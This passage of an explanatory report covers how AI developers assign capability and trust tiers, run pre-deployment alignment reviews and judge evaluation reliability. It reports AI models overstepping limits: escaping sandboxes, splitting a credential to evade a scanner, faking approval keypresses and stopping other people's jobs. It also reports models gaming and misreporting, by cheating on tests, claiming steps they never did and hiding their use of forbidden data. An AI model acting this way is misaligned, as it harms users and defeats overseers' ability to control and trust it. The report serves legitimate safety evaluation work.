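| During development | Security for the weights | Security controls | Security and other safeguards; a halt until OpenAI specifies them | Security for the weights |
| Use by staff | Deployment standard, for weapons | For cyber, safeguards against misalignment before large-scale use | Safeguards already required | For AI research, safeguards before high-risk use |
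| Outside release | Deployment standard, for weapons | For weapons and cyber, safeguards against misuse | Safeguards against misuse and misalignment | Safeguards and a safety case |

The safeguards may also depend on what competitors have released. If another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable protections, OpenAI may relax its own, but it must first judge that this wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change, and remain more protective than the other developer. Google also considers what other public models can do when it decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. A model could therefore get lighter safeguards than an equally capable one released a year earlier. This makes sense for a single release, since refusing to answer a question does little good if a rival's model answers it, but the danger is that each company will treat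 the others' releases as a reason to relax its own safeguards.

### When nobody can rule a threshold out

Developers have often assigned stricter tiers without showing that a model had crossed the threshold. Anthropic put Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 protections in May 2025 as a precaution. In February 2026, OpenAI took the same approach with GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's governance framework, the company has treated models as crossing a threshold when it couldn't rule this out, even without direct evidence.

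GPT-6 Astra went through both stages, from doubt to a firm designation. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out that Astra had Critical ability in cybersecurity. It had reached this conclusion the night before, based on a few days of internal tests and expert assessments. OpenAI tightened Astra's isolation, restricted its access to networks and tools, and began monitoring all its work as an agent. It also paused internal activities involving Astra that didn't yet meet the new security requirements.

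Twenty-five days later, OpenAI had enough evidence to designate Astra Critical. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen those flaws during training, OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra did much better on it than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also used two previously unknown flaws. In separate expert-led tests, it broke out of a well-defended browser's sandbox and ran commands on the host computer. It also combined several flaws in a well-defended operating system to gain full control from an ordinary account.

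This is strong evidence of dangerous ability, much stronger than a high score on an old benchmark. But it doesn't directly demonstrate the first Critical condition, which refers to "many hardened real-world critical systems". OpenAI's examples cover a browser engine, a browser and an operating system, so the company had to generalise from a few difficult targets to many. That seems reasonable, since collecting proof against power grids or hospital networks would itself be dangerous.

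The Astra case also exposed a gap in OpenAI's scheme, because the company was still defining its safeguards for Critical models while working with a model that might need them. The 2025 framework required OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards, and OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the rewrite was still under way on 18 August, when Astra had already come close to the Critical level. OpenAI did take substantial precautions, and on 1 September it judged the safeguards sufficient for release. It released the model two days later.

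Google faced similar doubt a month later. thezvi's *Gemini 4 Argon* reports that the frontier safety summary for that model couldn't rule out various thresholds. Google's separate safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), assesses the model against both critical and tracked levels for weapons. Google introduced another model on 28 October. Kavukcuoglu's *Gemini 4 Carbon* (2026) describes it as Google's strongest, with state-of-the-art cybersecurity capabilities. In November, OpenAI said it was holding back models such as GPT-6.1 Astra when it needed more time to meet its safety standards. A tier first used as a precaution for one exceptional model can quickly become the normal starting point for its successors.

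#### What precaution does to errors

A developer assigning a tier can mistakenly give a system wider permissions than it is fit for (a false pass) or keep it at narrower ones (a false hold). Assigning the stricter tier whenever doubt remains reduces false passes but increases false holds.

In the earlier example of 1,000 models, suppose no further test can separate the 99 dangerous models that passed from the 450 harmless ones that also passed. If the developer applies strict safeguards to all 549, it makes 450 false holds and one false pass, the dangerous model that failed the test. If it waits for proof before applying safeguards to any, it makes no false holds and 100 false passes. The strict rule is better if an average false pass does more than about 4.5 times as much harm as an average false hold (450 ÷ 99).

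A catastrophe that kills thousands would cost far more than that. But most models with a dangerous ability won't cause a catastrophe, so the average false pass costs much less than the worst one. False holds also do harm. OpenAI warns that Astra's safeguards may slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including long tasks that don't appear related to cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) adds that the limits will prevent some agencies and businesses from finding weaknesses in their own systems. Attackers might then exploit flaws that Astra could have helped to fix.

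Precaution also has a political drawback. Anthropic found that its precautionary decisions made a weak case for action by other companies, because it couldn't show that its models were dangerous. Precaution can justify one company's safeguards, but it gives a competitor or a government less reason to accept the same burdens.

### One model, several kinds of user

A developer can make false holds less harmful by giving different users different permissions. Under ASL-3, version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy allowed the company to give trusted users a version of a model with fewer safeguards if other controls, such as vetting, secure access and monitoring, provided equal assurance. Anthropic later configured one underlying model in two ways, as Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, so the model's capabilities alone don't determine what a particular customer may do.

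OpenAI divided Astra's users more finely. Most users get a version with strong restrictions on cyber work. For accounts that OpenAI considers higher risk, the model refuses a broader range of requests that could serve either attack or defence (*Safety overview*, OpenAI, 2026). A small group of testers got the advanced cyber features first, and OpenAI planned to extend access for defensive work through a programme called Daybreak Blue. OpenAI's published scores for Astra on the V8 flaws came from the Daybreak Blue version. These scores help to establish the model's capability tier, but overstate what an ordinary user could get from it.

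The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon, Google’s new AI model* reports that Google also released Argon first to vetted cyber defenders in its Fairwind programme, with paying developers and subscribers to follow. The article compares this caution with the rollout of Anthropic's Mythos models, which led to a dispute with the US government.

Restricting who can use a model can sometimes replace part of the testing. Google may skip a full capability assessment before a low-risk release, such as one to a few trusted testers, if its reviewers would accept the remaining risk even from a model that had reached a critical level of capability. The tier then depends partly on how well Google knows the testers.

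Assigning users to tiers also produces errors. If a programme admits 1,000 organisations and 1% of them are unsuitable, ten unsuitable organisations get the powerful version. If the model is rated Critical for cyber capability, one of them might be enough to cause serious harm. Stricter vetting would lower that number but exclude more legitimate defenders, especially small ones without the contacts or paperwork to prove their intentions.

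User tiers also work only while the developer controls the servers, because anyone who stole Astra's weights could run the model without the account checks, filters and monitoring. So the weights, which OpenAI encrypts, need the same protection no matter how few people are allowed to use the model's full abilities.

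## How alignment tests decide what a model may do unsupervised

A strong capability result can justify stricter safeguards but not wider permissions. Suppose two coding agents each fix 90% of the bugs in a test. When a locked file gets in the way, one agent stops and tells the programmer, while the other finds a way to unlock it. Only the agent that stops should work on live systems overnight, even though both have the same capability score.

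A weak model can also look obedient because it gives up before it has a chance to break a rule. When OpenAI's earlier models ran into the limits of a sandbox, they stopped and returned to the user. The model for long tasks that OpenAI paused in 2026 often kept trying, sometimes by looking for a way out of the sandbox. The earlier models' good record was therefore poor evidence of how a more persistent successor would behave.

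### Temptation, pressure and obstruction

For an alignment test, evaluators create a situation where breaking a rule would help a model finish its task. One method is to make the task impossible. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes a test in which a user might ask the model to forward an email that doesn't exist. The model should tell the user the email is missing and ask what to do. Anthropic also sets impossible coding problems and counts how often a model cheats. Mythos Preview cheated slightly less often than any earlier Anthropic model, whether or not it was told not to cheat.

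Evaluators can test how a model handles temptation by leaving forbidden information within its reach. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports such tests on the company's own infrastructure. Every Claude model tested occasionally hid that it had seen data it was not supposed to use. The models were less likely to admit using the data when the evaluators called this "cheating". Mythos 5 was about as dishonest as the others, but it much more often volunteered that it had seen leaked information.

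Evaluators can apply pressure through the instructions. Early versions of Mythos Preview acted more aggressively than two older Claude models when Andon Labs, an outside testing company, told them to pursue only a given goal in a competitive setting. Evaluators can also write the opening of a transcript so that the model appears to have already sabotaged its safeguards, then see whether it continues. Mythos Preview was more than twice as likely as earlier models to continue. This result is only weak evidence of how often a model would start such sabotage, since the evaluators wrote the first steps. It is more relevant to long tasks, where a model's own early lapse could set the pattern for what follows.

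Mythos Preview did worse than older models on both of these tests despite being Anthropic's best-aligned model by nearly every measure. Before letting a model act unsupervised, a developer therefore has to look at how it behaves in situations like those the permission would cover, as well as at its average results.

### Anthropic's 24-hour review

Before Mythos Preview, Anthropic let staff use a new snapshot as soon as evaluations during training suggested that it was ready. Early snapshots could therefore work in agentic coding tools, including in auto mode, which lets Claude Code act without human approval for each step. After large gains in capability during Mythos Preview's training, Anthropic added a check to reduce the risk that a misaligned model would act against Anthropic from inside the company's systems.

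The 24-hour hold applied to agentic tools such as Claude Code. During the hold, specialists in alignment, interpretability (the study of a model's internal workings) and security ran about a dozen quick assessments in parallel. The largest was an automated behavioural audit, in which another AI model played the user and simulated the environment. The team ran the audit again while suppressing internal signs that the model suspected a test. Security specialists also tried to get the model to steal its own weights or the company's root cryptographic keys. The team replayed a week of real staff requests to coding agents and reviewed the model's recent behaviour in training.

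The team also tested for things that would make misconduct harder to catch: how well the model could evade safeguards, whether it deliberately did badly on tests of dangerous capabilities (sandbagging), and how much it could reason without writing anything down. These capability results affect permissions only by limiting how much the developer can rely on monitoring. The developer can rely more heavily on a monitor if the model can't hide from it, but loses that assurance once the model learns how.

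The team found no evidence that the model had coherent goals of its own that conflicted with Anthropic's. It refused to steal the weights or keys even under pressure, and once told a user about a malicious instruction instead of following it. But it was better than its predecessor at completing a side task without a monitor noticing, and could do more reasoning without writing it down. It also misrepresented its work at times, for example by claiming to have completed steps it hadn't or submitting proofs it knew were wrong. The team thought these problems were still detectable, but harder to spot because of the model's competence.

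The team combined these findings and recommended proceeding, and Anthropic lifted the block after its research leaders reviewed the recommendation. This was reasonable for a model going into monitored use, but the same findings would have been a poor basis for unmonitored use.

### What the review missed

The most concerning behaviour appeared only later, in monitored internal use. Anthropic counted a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all involving early versions. They included the sandbox escape and the searches for withheld passwords. One version, asked to end a single evaluation job, stopped every similar job on the server, including other people's, despite warnings to be careful. Another posted internal technical material on a public page against the user's wishes. In a third case, the model started a second agent and wrote a script that simulated the keypress needed to approve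 that agent's commands, so a company relying on human approval would have recorded approvals that no person gave.

Anthropic's retrospective gives three reasons why the review missed the worst behaviour:

- **Rare behaviour:** many of the worst actions are rare, so evaluators need a large number of transcripts to find them. The automated auditor also struggles to fake very long sessions, since the files and command results it invents all have to agree with one another.
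- **Limited variety:** a small test group can't produce the range of situations that a whole company does. Admitting more people would have meant giving many of them access before Anthropic had decided whether this was safe.
- **Little time:** a 24-hour window encouraged the team to focus on the most blatant failures.

More time and computing power would help with two of these problems, but limited variety is harder to fix. Replaying a week of real requests was a sensible way to add variety without adding testers, but those requests were written for earlier models and couldn't fully represent the more independent work that staff would give Mythos Preview.

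Anthropic had some warning. Its automated review of several hundred thousand training transcripts found that the model tried to get around network restrictions in about 0.05% of training episodes and succeeded in about 0.01%, using the same technique as in the later sandbox escape. The sample covers much of the training process, so some of this evidence may have come after the 24-hour review. Anthropic says its monitoring of training had raised some concern before the model's first internal use, but that nobody knew how the behaviour would carry over to real work. Given this doubt, it could have allowed short sessions first and postponed long ones on networked computers.

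The review's main finding has held up so far. After investigating the incidents, Anthropic concluded that the model had been trying to finish users' tasks by unacceptable means, and found no sign of a hidden aim. But staff were about to give the model long tasks, so they also needed to know whether it would act recklessly while pursuing an ordinary aim, and the review gave them little evidence about that. Anthropic calls the review a coarse check on the most acute risks and still thinks it was worth doing. *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, describes the new review as an important detail that others had overlooked.

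### Reviews of later models

Anthropic said it would repeat the review for future models, rehearse the tests on an earlier snapshot, and run more evaluations inside the scaffolds that staff use. The system card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5, published two months later, has no separate section on a review before internal use. Anthropic may still have done one, but outsiders can't compare it with the earlier review.

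The later card describes more realistic alignment audits. Anthropic used real sandboxes and its own code, and the model seemed to have difficulty telling these from real work. Much of the useful evidence still came from monitored internal use. Mythos 5 got around restrictions to complete a task about as often as Mythos Preview had, and it sometimes interpreted its permissions too generously. In at least one "turf war", agents that shared resources used aggressive tactics against one another while working on maths problems. In another case, the model tried to pass off its code as a person's to avoid a second review. Anthropic's monitoring found no overtly malicious actions or long-term deception.

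In its system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports that the model outperformed all its predecessors on the automated behavioural audit. Anthropic again monitored internal use. The audit score is encouraging, but Mythos Preview also had excellent results for its time, and its early versions still caused dozens of incidents.

OpenAI now has a similar check for GPT-6 Astra, whose security measures include a "blocking alignment evaluation process before internal use". OpenAI also ran a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. In its account of preparing Astra for release, OpenAI says it had already tightened its alignment thresholds during the two-week pause in some frontier training that followed the Hugging Face breach.

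### Withdrawing access from a long-horizon model

The model that OpenAI paused in 2026 had already disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. OpenAI had designed it to work alone for very long periods and at first allowed only limited, monitored use inside the company.

In one internal evaluation, the model worked on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It found a significant improvement. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, but the contest's own instructions said to submit them on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and then submitted the result publicly. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen it, and six successive record entries cited it. This leak did little damage, but OpenAI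 couldn't undo it, and it couldn't have undone the leak of a password or trade secret either.

A security scanner blocked the model's first attempt to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem after detecting an access credential. The model then evaded the scanner by splitting the credential into two disguised pieces and rejoining them only when the program ran.

After incidents like these, OpenAI withdrew access and used the failures to build new tests. It found that its models were worse at retaining instructions during long tasks. Training them to retain those instructions helped them stay within their limits. OpenAI also added a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions and can pause the session until the user has reviewed it.

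To test the new safeguards, OpenAI recreated a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more misconduct than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. In one of the missed cases, the model ran a command that would have stopped every process it had permission to stop on its machine, but the command timed out. Such a command might cause little harm on a disposable research machine, but at Tier 3 in the earlier coding example it could shut down a live service. A developer would have to reassess the severity of such misses before widening the model's permissions.

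OpenAI then restored limited access, and in the several weeks before its July report it saw no serious attempt to get around the safeguards. This is useful evidence, but it doesn't rule out attempts that the monitor missed. The replays also had limits, because the model doesn't always repeat misconduct in the same situation.

OpenAI's response was stricter than Anthropic's. Anthropic adjusted Mythos Preview's training after incidents but kept using the model, while OpenAI stopped using its own model until it had changed both the model and its safeguards. Stopping is safer if the cause is unclear. But a developer can withdraw access only after something has gone wrong, so it also has to keep initial permissions narrow enough that the first failure causes only tolerable harm.

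### Refusing to advance GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in ChatGPT and Codex in October for more complex tasks with less human help. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model showed more deceptive behaviour than its predecessor in internal tests. In some tests it didn't accurately disclose what it had done, and it tended to go beyond its authorised task without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within scope or for how it reported its work to the user.

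According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the model had improved in other ways, such as being less prone to "laziness", or slacking off when a task became difficult. OpenAI had to weigh this persistence against the risk of unauthorised actions. Persistence had also helped the long-horizon model escape its sandbox, so the same change can improve a model's results on a capability test and worsen them on an alignment test.

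Jain also said GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* notes that the reports don't identify the evaluations, so outsiders can't tell how far the model fell short. The decision appears to have rested on tests rather than an accident, since OpenAI said a different model had caused the sandbox breach of 20 September.

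News outlets disagreed about whether the decision was final. Mint's headline called it a pause, while Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, called it a cancellation. By 10 November, OpenAI's *Safety* page listed two related models, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra, but not GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI said that month that it was holding back such models until they met its standards, which suggests that it might still release Astra.

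GPT-6.1 Astra failed to reach external deployment, one of OpenAI's three stages, but that alone didn't require OpenAI to withdraw it from internal use. Jain said the company sets a particularly high bar for models it releases to users. That makes sense for a product with a huge number of users, but a much lower bar for honesty inside the company would be risky. A model that misreports its work could do serious harm if researchers rely on it to test or build its successors.

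The three decisions also differ in how strongly they show that alignment tests constrain developers. Anthropic's review took a day and ended in approval, so nobody knows whether Anthropic would have acted on a bad result. OpenAI paused the long-horizon model because of incidents in use, after its tests had missed the problem. The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest sign of the three that a poor alignment result can stop a model from advancing, because OpenAI gave up a planned product the day before its annual developer conference.

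### Safety cases and pass marks

A pass mark is a score that a system must reach, such as staying within its instructions in 99% of test runs. A safety case is an argument, based on evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Google reviews safety cases when a model reaches a critical level. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) trace safety cases to safety-critical industries and define them in terms of a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies them to the most advanced AI systems. It defines deployment to include both release to certain users and use for certain real-world tasks, and notes that safety cases can also inform decisions about internal use. A developer could therefore have a good safety case for one permission tier and none for the next.

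Suppose the software company in the earlier example wants to move its coding agent to Tier 3, where it can release changes unattended. A safety case might make three claims:

1. The agent rarely exceeds its instructions on tasks of this length.
2. If it does, a bad release can reach only 1% of customers.
3. Staff will notice and stop the release before it goes further.

The company would need different evidence for each claim. It could test the agent's conduct with long runs, the release cap by trying to break it, and the staff with unannounced drills.

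A pass mark of 99% would measure only how often an agent stays within its instructions, not how many customers its lapses could affect. Suppose one agent stays within its instructions on 99.2% of tasks and can release changes to every customer at once, while another does so on 98.5% of tasks and can reach only 1% of customers. Only the first agent would pass. If each lapse harms every customer it reaches equally, that agent does about 53 times as much expected harm per task (0.8% × 100% of customers, compared with 1.5% × 1%).

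Anthropic uses this kind of argument in its assessment of Mythos 5. One risk it considers is that the model might undermine research at another AI developer. It counts both the model's apparent lack of inclination to do so and the limits on who may use it for such work as moderate reasons for reassurance. It counts monitoring as a weak reason, because it sees much less of what happens at other companies. A reader can challenge each rating separately, but Anthropic gives no rule for how many moderate reasons are enough, so its conclusion that the overall risk is "very low" still depends heavily on judgement.

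A safety case should also explain apparent conflicts in the evidence. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. But Mint reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, found Astra more likely than Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations. One possible explanation is that Astra is more skilled and can complete attacks that Sol would attempt without success. OpenAI also found Astra less likely to include incriminating information in its written reasoning. If the flags in the Codex simulation came from a monitor that read this reasoning, some of the improvement might only mean that the monitor had less to detect. A good safety case would have to investigate these possibilities, which setting a pass mark for each test would not require.

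A developer usually writes its own safety case and wants it to succeed. A long argument can hide a weak step, and people under pressure to release a product can keep finding reasons for reassurance. A pass mark that the company set in advance is harder to argue with. Pass marks are therefore most useful as vetoes. A failure is enough to hold a model back, but a pass is only one piece of evidence for giving it wider permissions.

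For Mythos Preview in February 2026, a safety case would have had to include the claim that the model behaved acceptably during long tasks on networked computers. The team had about a dozen sets of results but little evidence for that claim. Writing the claim down might have led Anthropic to start with shorter tasks or tighter network limits.

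## How often a test puts a system in the wrong tier

A pass mark is useful only if the same system would get roughly the same score again. If an agent scores 99.2% on Monday and 98.6% on Tuesday, a pass mark of 99% puts it in a different tier each day. A test's reliability is how closely repeated measurements of the same system agree. A reliable test can still measure the wrong thing and produce the same misleading score every time.

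Scores vary partly because of sampling error, which comes from chance in the choice of tasks and in how the system behaves on each run. Evaluators can reduce this error by using more tasks and more runs. Scores also depend on the scaffold, the budget and the scoring rule, and repeating the test doesn't remove those differences.

### Luck in runs and tasks

An agent can solve a task on one attempt and fail on the next, because language models choose their words partly at random. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured this variation on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems. They ran three openly available models through the set ten times in each of four setups, for 60,000 attempts in all. Within a setup, a model's best run beat its worst by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Turning off the random word choice didn't help, because small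 differences remain in how servers carry out the calculations. Two attempts at the same problem often diverged within the first few per cent of the text and led to different solutions.

The choice of tasks adds more uncertainty. One of the models, DeepSWE-preview, averaged 31.4% in one setup, with a standard deviation of only 1 point between runs. But all ten runs used the same 500 problems. If those problems are a random sample of the work a company cares about, the 95% margin of error on a single run is

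$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.314 \times 0.686}{500}} \approx 0.041,$$

or about 4 points either way. A company that looked only at the spread between runs would be too confident about how the agent would do on other work.

*A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) keeps these two kinds of uncertainty apart, using repeated attempts to describe the agent's variability and confidence intervals to describe doubt about the overall estimate. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) borrows a measure from clinical research, the intraclass correlation. In its simplest form,

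$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{task}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{task}} + \sigma^2_{\text{run}}},$$

where $\sigma^2_{\text{task}}$ is the variance between tasks and $\sigma^2_{\text{run}}$ is the variance between attempts at the same task. If the result is close to 1, the agent solves much the same tasks each time, so evaluators learn more from new tasks than from repeats. If it is close to 0, success on any given task is mostly luck.

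An average score can also obscure the number a tier depends on. With a different scaffold, DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of the problems on a single attempt. It solved 52.9% at least once in five attempts, but only 15.5% all five times. For a capability tier, the 52.9% is more relevant, because an attacker can keep trying. A trust tier needs a measure closer to the 15.5%, because an agent has to behave well every time. An agent that behaves well on 99.9% of tasks has only a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 without a lapse.

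Stronger models may vary less, but the number of attempts still affects their scores. SRE-Bench tests whether a model can work out what a program does without its source code. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 88.0% of the benchmark's tasks in one attempt and 99.2% within four. OpenAI applies a stricter standard when it tests resistance to jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's refusals). According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a model succeeds only if it resists all of a given number of attacks.

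Adding error bars to model evaluations is a fairly recent practice. *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks* (2026) credits Miller (2024) with a direct proposal for adding them, including paired comparisons, in which two models attempt the same tasks. Because a hard set of tasks lowers both scores, the difference between the models is easier to measure. To limit extra runs, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) released optstop, a tool that continues testing where uncertainty is high and stops where the estimate is already precise or stable.

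### Differences that more runs don't remove

Devstral-2, another model in the study by Bjarnason and colleagues, scored 63.5% with one scaffold and 34.9% with the other. The standard deviation between runs was 1.5 points or less with each scaffold. Evaluators who used only one scaffold could have repeated the test ten times and got a precise score without discovering the difference of almost 29 points.

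The same problem affects the strongest models. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% and 99.9% on the same benchmark, a set of unfamiliar games without instructions. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, tested the model in two harnesses (scaffolds). In the standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep. The other harness used OpenAI's features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condense long conversations.

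The two headline scores also came from different settings for how much the model reasons. At the maximum setting, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 98.6% with OpenAI's features. At the "high" setting, it scored 54.8% and 99.9%. With the reasoning setting held constant, the harness changed the score by 36 to 45 points.

OpenAI had found a similar effect in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% with the same two features. OpenAI has an interest in settings that suit its models, but ARC Prize's results for Astra support its main finding.

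A careless comparison can mix scores from the two harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how news coverage, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. The 7.8% came from the standard harness, where Astra's best score was 62.7%. Astra was still far ahead, but readers would have greatly overestimated its lead.

Both of Astra's scores are valid, and which one to use depends on the decision. The standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies. The higher score is more relevant to a capability tier because OpenAI uses these features in ChatGPT and Codex, where ordinary users can benefit from them. For a trust tier, evaluators should test the agent in the scaffold it will work in.

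#### Budgets

Evaluators usually stop a run once a model has processed a set number of tokens, which are short pieces of text. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates how long a cybersecurity task can be, measured by the time a skilled person would need, before a model's chance of success falls below 80%. For the strongest models, that length rose from roughly 2 hours to 14 when the limit increased from 2.5 million tokens per task to 50 million. On one simulated attack that would take an expert about 20 hours, no model succeeded with fewer than 30 million tokens.

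A small budget cuts off the longest tasks first, so it tends to make a model look weaker than it is. On a capability test this produces false passes, in which the developer applies lighter safeguards than the model needs. Extra runs at the same budget would only make the low estimate look more certain. AISI recommends testing at several budgets and checking whether the score has stopped rising. Not every test needs this, since on a health benchmark every model's score levelled off within its usual budget.

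#### Scoring rules

METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon, the length of software task, in skilled human time, that a model completes half the time. The model often cheated. On one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR worked out the result in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
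| Count as failure (METR's standard) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Counting cheating as failure may underrate a model that might have solved the task honestly without the shortcut, while counting it as success credits the model with programming work it didn't do. Discarding the attempts that involved cheating left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

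METR doesn't consider any of the three numbers robust. It relied instead on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend, and concluded that the model wasn't significantly beyond the state of the art.

The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that all five models in a set of AISI cybersecurity tests tried to cheat, from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. When those attempts succeed, the rule for scoring them could by itself change a result by several points.

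### What a clean record can show

Alignment tests have a further difficulty, because the failures that matter most can be very rare. Suppose an agent fails at a true rate of $p$ and every run is independent. The chance of seeing no failures in $n$ runs is $(1-p)^n$. To find the 95% upper bound on the failure rate, set that chance to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

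Statisticians call this the rule of three. It shows how little a short clean record can rule out:

| Runs without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Chance that this many runs would reveal a behaviour with a rate of 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 9.5% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 95% |

An agent that does 200 tasks a day can meet a 1% bound on its failure rate and still fail about twice a day.

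Apollo Research's tests of GPT-6 Astra, described in OpenAI's system card, show the value of a large sample. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. If Apollo had run Astra only 100 times, it would have had about an 84% chance of seeing no falsification. Across 54,218 tasks in OpenAI's simulation of internal coding work, Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and Sol received 73, a gap that chance would rarely produce. With 2,000 tasks, OpenAI would have expected about one flag for Astra and three for Sol, too few to tell the models apart.

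The rule of three also assumes that the runs are independent. If evaluators run 30 scenarios ten times each, and the scenario alone determines whether the agent misbehaves, they have only 30 independent observations, and the upper bound rises from 1% to about 10%. Anthropic runs 2,300 sessions per model in its automated behavioural audit, using about 1,150 scenarios. If a behaviour never appeared, the bound would be 0.13% if the sessions were independent and 0.26% if sessions from the same scenario always had the same result. Either way, the audit could easily miss a behaviour that occurs in 0.01% of sessions.

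#### Completions and test runs

Such behaviour can be rare. Anthropic's monitoring of internal use detected Mythos Preview trying to get around restrictions in less than 0.01% of completions, mostly from early versions. Because that rate counts completions rather than test runs, it doesn't establish that evaluators needed about 30,000 clean test runs to rule out a problem this rare.

A completion is a single response from the model, and an agent may produce hundreds during one task. If a task involved 200 completions, each with an independent 0.01% chance of a bypass attempt, about 2% of such tasks would include one. A few hundred realistic runs of that length would probably reveal the problem, but Anthropic had trouble producing such sessions in its 24-hour review.

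The true rate per task could be higher or lower than 2%. Bypass attempts were most common when the model lacked the access it needed or when a fault blocked its work, so they probably clustered in certain tasks. The monitoring may also have missed some. A developer needs to know what a monitoring rate counts and which situations produced it before using it to plan a test.

#### Zero failures

OpenAI's launch post reports a failure rate of 0.0% for Astra and 48.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol on a honeypot test, which leaves a forbidden target within the model's reach. Even a small test could show that Astra did much better, but showing that its true failure rate is close to zero takes many more runs. No failures in 100 runs is consistent with a true rate of up to 3%, while no failures in 10,000 runs is consistent with a rate of up to 0.03%.

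AISI tested a similar tendency and got a different result. It put Astra in simulated cybersecurity exercises where internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. When the instructions didn't mention whether the internet was off limits, Astra took malicious actions against outside targets in 60 of 499 runs (12%). When the instructions ruled it out more explicitly, Astra did so in 2 of 500 (0.4%). This 30-fold difference is too large to be sampling error. A test with no failures therefore bounds the failure rate only under the conditions tested. Six days after Astra's release, OpenAI added a note to the system card saying that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings.

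### False passes and false holds

Suppose a developer tests 1,000 systems before giving them wider permissions, and 5% of them are unfit. The test catches 80% of the unfit systems and wrongly holds back 10% of the fit ones.

| | Passed | Held | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fit | 855 | 95 | 950 |
| Unfit | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Total | 865 | 135 | 1,000 |

The false pass rate, the share of unfit systems that pass, is 20%, but only 10 of the 865 systems that pass (1.2%) are unfit. The false hold rate, the share of fit systems that the test holds back, is 10%, but 95 of the 135 held systems (70%) are fit. A developer who heard only the false hold rate might not expect most of the held systems to be fit.

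These results depend heavily on how common unfit systems are. If 20% of the systems were unfit, the same test would pass 760, of which 40 (5.3%) would be unfit. It would hold 240, of which 80 (33%) would be fit. The share of passing systems that are unfit could therefore be much larger in the next generation of models, even if the test were just as accurate.

Nobody knows the tests' real error rates for the most advanced models. Developers release only a few each year, and an unfit model can look exactly like a fit one until its first rare failure. Researchers can estimate the false pass rate by deliberately training some models to misbehave and counting how many pass the test. AISI used this kind of exercise, called an auditing game, to evaluate ten methods of detecting sandbagging. Such an estimate may be too low if deliberate faults are easier to find than accidental ones.

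### How much risk justifies access

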